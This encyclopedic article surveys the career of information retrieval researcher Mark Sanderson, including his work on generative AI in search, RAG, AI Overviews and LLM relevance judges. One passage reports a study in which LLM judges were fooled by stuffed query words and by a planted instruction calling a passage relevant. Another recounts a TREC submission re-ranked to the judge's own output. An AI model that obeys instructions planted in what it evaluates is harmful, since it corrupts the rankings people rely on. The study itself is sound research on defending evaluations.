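The study was part of Trippas's doctoral research, which Sanderson supervised from March 2015, according to RMIT University. Trippas presented the work at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The seminar's report is *Conversational Search* (2020). Trippas and Sanderson also worked with Damiano Spina and Cavedon on a 2021 analysis of how people find media using only audio. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a book-length survey, cites the analysis.

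### The ADM+S centre

Sanderson is a chief investigator at the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). The council funds the centre, which began in 2020 and studies automated systems, including search engines, and their effects on people and institutions. Julian Thomas of RMIT is the director. The chief investigators, who come from nine Australian universities, lead the centre's four research programs, on data, institutions, machines and people, and its work on fields such as health and news.

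In November 2025, ADM+S's *Chief Investigators* page listed three leads for the Machines program: Sanderson, Paul Henman of the University of Queensland and Jason Potts of RMIT. Flora Salim of the University of New South Wales was co-lead. By June 2026, the page listed Sanderson as the only lead, with Salim still co-lead, and no longer included Henman or Potts among the chief investigators. The handover may have happened before the centre updated the page.

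Sanderson also co-leads the centre's research training with Mark Andrejevic of Monash University and Heather Horst of Western Sydney University. He was a judge at the centre's 2025 hackathon, according to ADM+S's *Judges*.

### Conferences, awards and editing

Sanderson has held most of the senior jobs at SIGIR, the field's main conference. He was general chair in 2004, while at Sheffield, and a programme chair in 2009 and 2012. A general chair is responsible for the whole event, including the venue and the budget. Programme chairs oversee the reviewing and make the final decisions on which papers to accept. In 2017 he was also a programme chair of CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management that SIGIR co-sponsors.

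Reviewing for the 2025 conference involved 44 area chairs, 145 senior committee members, 1,101 other committee members and 369 additional reviewers, according to Mitra (2025) in *ACM SIGIR Annual Business Meeting 2025*.

In 2025 Sanderson and Hamed Zamani of the University of Massachusetts Amherst were SIGIR's awards chairs. They chaired the committee for the Test of Time Award, which goes to a SIGIR conference paper from about a decade earlier for its lasting influence. The committee chose a paper by Julian McAuley and colleagues on recommending products from their images. Others chaired the best paper awards and the selection of new SIGIR Academy members.

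Sanderson and Zamani were also among the five guest editors of a 2021 special issue of *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*. The five wrote its introduction, *Conversational Search and Recommendation*. Guest editors organise the reviewing for a single issue and recommend or decide which papers appear in it.

### Election to the SIGIR Academy

SIGIR elected Sanderson to its Academy in 2024. The Academy dates from 2021 and honours people for their cumulative contributions to information retrieval. Election is an official award of the Association for Computing Machinery, SIGIR's parent body. The other new members that year were Fernando Diaz, Donna Harman of TREC, Mounia Lalmas and Yiqun Liu.

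According to ACM SIGIR's *SIGIR Academy*, the selection committee considers a person's career contributions, their impact through new research directions, innovations or service, their influence on others' work, and their participation in the SIGIR community. Candidates may nominate themselves or be nominated by someone else, and two other people must endorse each nomination. Seven members selected the 2024 group.

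By then the Academy had 42 members, including several researchers whom Sanderson had worked with or whose work he had built on. C. J. van Rijsbergen, Bruce Croft and Ellen Voorhees were among the first members, and Justin Zobel and Nicola Ferro joined in 2022 and 2023. The criteria include service as well as research, so election is not an endorsement of any particular finding. Sanderson told Campbell that he owed his election to collaboration with his students.

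### Grants, papers and citations

Two ADM+S accounts give very different totals for Sanderson's career.

| | Undated profile, before May 2024 | Campbell, 1 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Over $11 million "raised" | "Investigator on" over $50 million |
| Papers | Over 150 | Over 300 |
| Citations | About 10,000 | Over 13,000 |

The grant figures probably measure different things. The larger figure, $50 million, can include the full value of grants that Sanderson shared with many other investigators, even when somebody else led the project. SEEK's $394,000 would count towards it, for example, although Cavedon led that project. The smaller figure may be closer to what Sanderson alone won or controlled, but "raised" does not necessarily mean that he led every grant in it.

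Sanderson's own list of projects is more informative about his role, although it gives no amounts and has no project that started after 2017:

| Role | Projects |
|---|---|
| Led or coordinated the project | Avalanche forecasting at Glasgow (1997), Eurovision (2002–2003), Tripod (2007–2009), TRIIBE and Sub-Collections at RMIT (both 2013–2015) |
| Coordinated it jointly | Clarity (2001–2003) and its extension to a Latvian partner (2002–2003) |
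| Led Sheffield's part | MIND (2001–2003), SPIRIT (2002–2005), BRICKS (2004–2007), TrebleCLEF (2008–2009) |
| Shared the leadership of a project or of Sheffield's part | CiQuest (2000–2003), Memoir (2006–2008), EFIREval (2010–2011), ACCURAT (2010–2012), EPIC (2017–2019) |

The avalanche project adapted a text search system to forecasting. The Australian Research Council funded both RMIT projects that Sanderson led, and the European Union funded EPIC.

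The two paper totals do not strictly conflict, since 300 is also "over 150", but the lower one was probably years out of date. By 2022, dblp listed 80 journal articles, excluding conference papers, which make up much of the field's published research.

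## Research and public statements on generative AI and search

Since 2023, Sanderson has commented several times on how generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, is affecting search. The text systems run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Most of his comments are short, and some were written with others. His research on the same questions, nearly all of it with colleagues, is more detailed.

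### Public comments from 2023 to 2026

Sanderson wrote *Google turns 25* (2023) with Julian Thomas, Kieran Hegarty and Lisa Given for the search engine's birthday that September. They expected people would commonly read a short summary at the top of the results page instead of digging for information. They worried that readers would become complacent and "blindly trust" these summaries, and advised checking them against original sources. They also doubted that better search would improve access, because more content was moving behind paywalls.

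The forecast about summaries was right. In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above its list of results. By July 2025 Google was reporting that they had more than 2 billion users (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026).

In March 2024 Australia's competition regulator opened an inquiry into search engines, and Sanderson commented in RMIT University's *Experts available*. He thought Google's results might well have improved, but advertising had grown and become harder to tell from ordinary results. He was also surprised at how little market share chatbots such as ChatGPT had taken from the big search engines, though he said they might come to dominate.

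On 17 April, Sanderson, Daniel Angus, Aaron Snoswell, Dana McKay and Johanne Trippas made a joint submission for the ADM+S centre, *Submission to the Digital platform services inquiry* (2024). They could only speculate about how far chatbots competed with search engines, but they cited an RMIT study of prompts that crowd workers had typed into Google's chatbot. Nearly half of the prompts had no follow-up, and 36% of the users wrote prompts averaging 15 words or fewer, much like web queries. They cautiously concluded that chatbots did compete with search. This is compatible with Sanderson's surprise a month earlier, because people can use a chatbot like a search engine without giving up search engines.

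They also warned that product placements inside a chatbot's answers could make advertising harder to distinguish from ordinary results. They recommended letting outsiders study what people click on under the model Meta uses for its data on shared links. Meta groups users by country, age bracket and gender, adds random noise to the figures, and lets approved researchers analyse the data only inside a secure system.

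Sanderson's latest comment is in RMIT University's *Is the Google search dead?* (May 2026), a question he answered, "No, but it now plays a partnership role with AI." He explained that an AI tool often turns a question into several web searches and bases its answer on the documents they find. He added that people no longer have to know the right keyword, and that the keyword was becoming less dominant after 70 years as the main way to find information.

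He dated the idea of searching by keyword to 1952, as he and Bruce Croft had in *The History of Information Retrieval Research* (2012). They traced it to Mortimer Taube and colleagues, who proposed indexing each document by a list of single words, called Uniterms, instead of by its place in a library classification. A report on ice forming on aircraft wings, for example, could be indexed under "ice", "aircraft" and "wing", and a reader could find it with any combination of the three. In later tests at Cranfield, Uniterms performed at least as well as the traditional schemes.

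### Does AI replace search or use it?

In 2026 Sanderson described a process called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If someone asks whether gas or a heat pump is the cheaper way to heat a small flat in Melbourne, for example, a RAG system first searches for documents, and a language model then writes an answer from them.

1. The system turns the question into one or more queries, such as "heat pump running costs" and "gas prices Melbourne".
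2. A search engine runs each query and ranks the matching documents.
3. The system gives the language model the question and text from the top-ranked documents.
4. The model writes an answer from that text, often with links to its sources.

Developers adopted RAG largely to reduce hallucination, in which a model generates false statements presented as fact. Without RAG, a model relies only on what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date. With RAG, the answer also depends on the search. The search engine may miss the best page on heat pumps, and even if it finds that page, the answer may misrepresent its contents.

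AI Overviews work in much this way, combining a Gemini model with Google's ranking system. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages cited for it. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. The researchers found no support for another 7.0% in the text they could retrieve. Nearly 30% of the cited websites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query, so the Overviews do not simply summarise the results listed below them.

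Sanderson's remark about the keyword describes how people search better than how the systems work. In RAG, the user can ask a full question, but the system may still turn it into short keyword queries. Vector retrieval moves further away from keywords. A language model represents every document and query as a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and the search engine returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. A search for "nanny" can then find an advertisement for a governess without a list of synonyms. The 2024 submission gave the example of Redbubble, an online art marketplace that had added vector retrieval to parts of its search engine.

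Sanderson's colleague Oleg Zendel took a similar view of Google's AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions and reached Australia in October 2025. Zendel said in ADM+S's *Google’s AI Mode* (2025) that it "isn't replacing search, it's extending it".

"Partnership" is a fair description of how the software works, but many websites are losing visitors. According to Xu and colleagues, a field experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found that Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Ashwin Nagappa, also of ADM+S, argued that publishers who lose visitors have less reason to produce good material, which would eventually leave AI systems with poorer sources. Losing visitors would also give publishers another reason to charge for access, a trend that Sanderson, Thomas, Hegarty and Given pointed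 out in 2023.

In their 2024 submission, Sanderson and his colleagues described speed as a major obstacle to using generative AI in search itself. They wrote that Google and Bing aimed to respond in under a quarter of a second, that people used slower search engines less, and that generative AI could rarely keep up. Google began the general release of AI Overviews the next month, and by 2025 they were available in 229 countries, so slow generation did not keep AI off the main results page. An Overview may still take longer than a quarter of a second, since a search engine can show its ordinary results first and add the summary when it is ready.

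Sanderson's surprise at the chatbots' small share also dates from an early stage of the market. By May 2026, RMIT was introducing his comments by noting that people increasingly used chatbots for general searches. His point about advertising has held up better. Xu and colleagues found Google's own advertisements on pages with AI Overviews, sometimes above the Overview.

### Can LLM judges replace people?

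In their 2024 submission, Sanderson and his co-authors treated Microsoft's use of the language model GPT-4 to make relevance judgments as the most striking application of generative AI in search, though users never saw it. Microsoft had revealed in a talk at RMIT in May 2023 that GPT-4 was making most of these judgments for its search engine, Bing, which used them to train its ranking software. Bing had previously paid a large team of crowd workers to make the judgments. According to the submission, GPT-4 replaced nearly all of this work, which people in the field had assumed only humans could do.

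A language model used in this way is called an LLM judge. LLM judges are appealing because human judging had always limited the size of test collections. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter that Sanderson co-wrote, reported that LLMs might already be better than crowd workers and other paid assessors at basic relevance judgments.

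Sanderson has also studied whether LLMs can write the queries for a test collection. People looking for the same information type different queries, and a collection with one query per information need misses this variety. In *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?* (2023), Marwah Alaofi, Luke Gallagher, Sanderson, Falk Scholer and Paul Thomas had a model write queries from short descriptions of information needs. The model's queries were less varied than people's, but they retrieved many of the same documents.

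The group's next study, *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas, Scholer and Sanderson, 2024), exposed a weakness in LLM judges. Some models agreed with human judges about as often as humans agree with each other. But the models called passages relevant more often than people did, especially passages containing query words. The researchers therefore inserted query words into random and irrelevant passages, which made the models much more likely to call them relevant. Some models also followed an instruction, planted in the passage, to judge it relevant. The paper's full title ends with an example of both techniques, "best café near me; this paper is perfectly relevant".

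The study tested models available in 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool. It still shows that high overall agreement can hide a systematic error. If a search engine were trained to rank pages using such judgments, website owners could benefit by stuffing their pages with likely query words.

Ian Soboroff, who helps run TREC, went further in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), advising against LLM judges for TREC-style test collections. One reason he gives is that a test must predict what people want better than the system being tested does. If the same model both ranks documents and judges the ranking, the system can get a near-perfect score even if its results aren't useful.

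Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz knew that a 2024 TREC task would use an LLM judge called UMBRELA, so they submitted results re-ranked according to UMBRELA's output, and their submission scored well. Dietz and Clarke then joined Sanderson and six others to write *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), on the validity of evaluations by LLMs.

In June 2025 Sanderson moderated a panel in Tokyo at NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart to TREC, titled "LLMs and offline test collections: a dangerous distraction or a vital new tool?" The *Sitemap* of his website lists an item by him with the same title in the conference proceedings. Chen, Ai and colleagues (2025) describe a debate about the opportunities and risks in *Report on the 18th Round of NII Testbeds and Community for Information*, but attribute neither position to Sanderson.

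His fullest published position is in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote with five Microsoft researchers. The paper treats an evaluation as valid to the extent that it measures what people care about. It considers the best judge to be someone who knows the topic and really had the information need, and calls that person's judgments "gold". Crowd workers, students and LLMs are third parties guessing what that person would think, so a disagreement between an LLM and a crowd worker does not by itself show which is wrong.

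Suppose a searcher has marked 100 documents as relevant or not. Crowd workers match 70 of those decisions and an LLM matches 80, so the LLM is the better judge by this measure. The LLM and the crowd workers must disagree on at least 10 documents and could disagree on as many as 50. The LLM could still be riskier to use if most of its 20 mistakes came from marking irrelevant pages full of query words as relevant, because a search engine or a website owner could exploit that pattern.

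The choice between human and LLM judges can substantially change how search systems rank. In *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information*, McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2026) introduced a collection of emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and used it to rank 56 search systems, once with human judgments and once with an LLM's. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.62, well below the usual standard of 0.9. The rankings disagreed about which system was better in about 19% of pairs, or nearly 300 of 1,540. The human judges were crowd workers, so by the argument of Thomas and colleagues, the LLM's judgments were not necessarily the wrong ones.

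Thomas and colleagues reject a ban on LLM judges and recommend testing every kind of judge. One method is to deliberately make search results worse, for example by adding off-topic documents or switching off spelling correction, and check that the scores fall. Inserting query words into irrelevant passages, as the 2024 study did, would be a good test of this kind.

In their 2026 paper, they concede that LLMs seem poor at judging medical text. Their main evidence for LLM judges is the finding that Bing's LLM matched gold judgments more often than third-party humans did. Thomas, Nick Craswell and Seth Spielman also co-wrote the Microsoft paper that reported this finding, so their 2026 paper does not independently confirm it.

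### Do people check AI answers?

Sanderson and his co-authors warned in 2023 about blind trust in summaries. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026), with Sanderson as third author, recorded what people look at when an AI Overview appears above the ordinary results. In late 2025, 36 people each completed ten search tasks in a laboratory at RMIT. One task was to find out how much the average American gives to charity each year. Participants clicked a link that ran a prewritten query and saw a copy of a Google results page, with an Overview above ten results. They could open the results and take as long as they liked.

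| Average per results page | AI Overview | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking | 27.3 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| Time per word of text | 170 milliseconds | 34 milliseconds |

The Overview held people's attention for nearly twice as long as the ordinary results, which contained 2.8 times as many words. As in older studies, attention concentrated at the top left of the page, where the Overview now appeared. Allawati and colleagues compared their figures with a 2020 study that Sanderson had also worked on. The first ordinary result received 31% of looking time in the 2020 study, on a page with no answer above it, but only 9% below an AI Overview. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and pages.

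People divided their attention more evenly when a task required them to understand a subject. They spent an average of 25.9 seconds on the Overview and 18.5 on the results, a difference that was not statistically significant. When a task only required a fact, they averaged 32.9 seconds on the Overview and 13.5 on the results.

Of the 33 participants who answered questions about trust, 15 found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 favored the Overviews, and 6 gave mixed or neutral answers. On usefulness, 15 preferred the Overviews and 12 preferred the ordinary results. Eight people mentioned the need to check AI summaries.

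These answers call for some caution. The researchers had removed the source links from the Overviews because the links were incompatible with the eye-tracking equipment. This took away the easiest way to check a claim and probably lowered trust, since four participants complained about missing sources. Every participant had a university degree, and about three-quarters were under 29.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used the browsing records of 900 adults in the United States through March 2025 to study what people do when links are present.

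| Share of visits to Google results pages | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | n/a |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Overviews appear more often for some kinds of query, such as questions, which could explain part of the gap. But the differences remained after the researchers controlled for the query's length and form, and the field experiment by Agarwal and Sen also found that Overviews reduce clicks. However, Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March.

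Few people, then, open the cited sources. Click records cannot show whether people check an Overview by reading the results beneath it. He, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SearchLog*, built a recording tool to help fill this gap. The participants at RMIT spent about a third of their looking time on those results, and may have spent some of it checking the Overview. Fewer clicks are not always a bad sign, either. In the 1998 snippet study, readers with better summaries opened far fewer documents and judged them more accurately.

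However, those summaries were sentences copied from the document. A language model writes an AI Overview, and a reader who never opens the cited page will usually miss a claim that the page does not support. The click data therefore support the 2023 warning, at least about checking original sources. Neither the eye-tracking study nor the browsing records tested whether people notice when an Overview is wrong.
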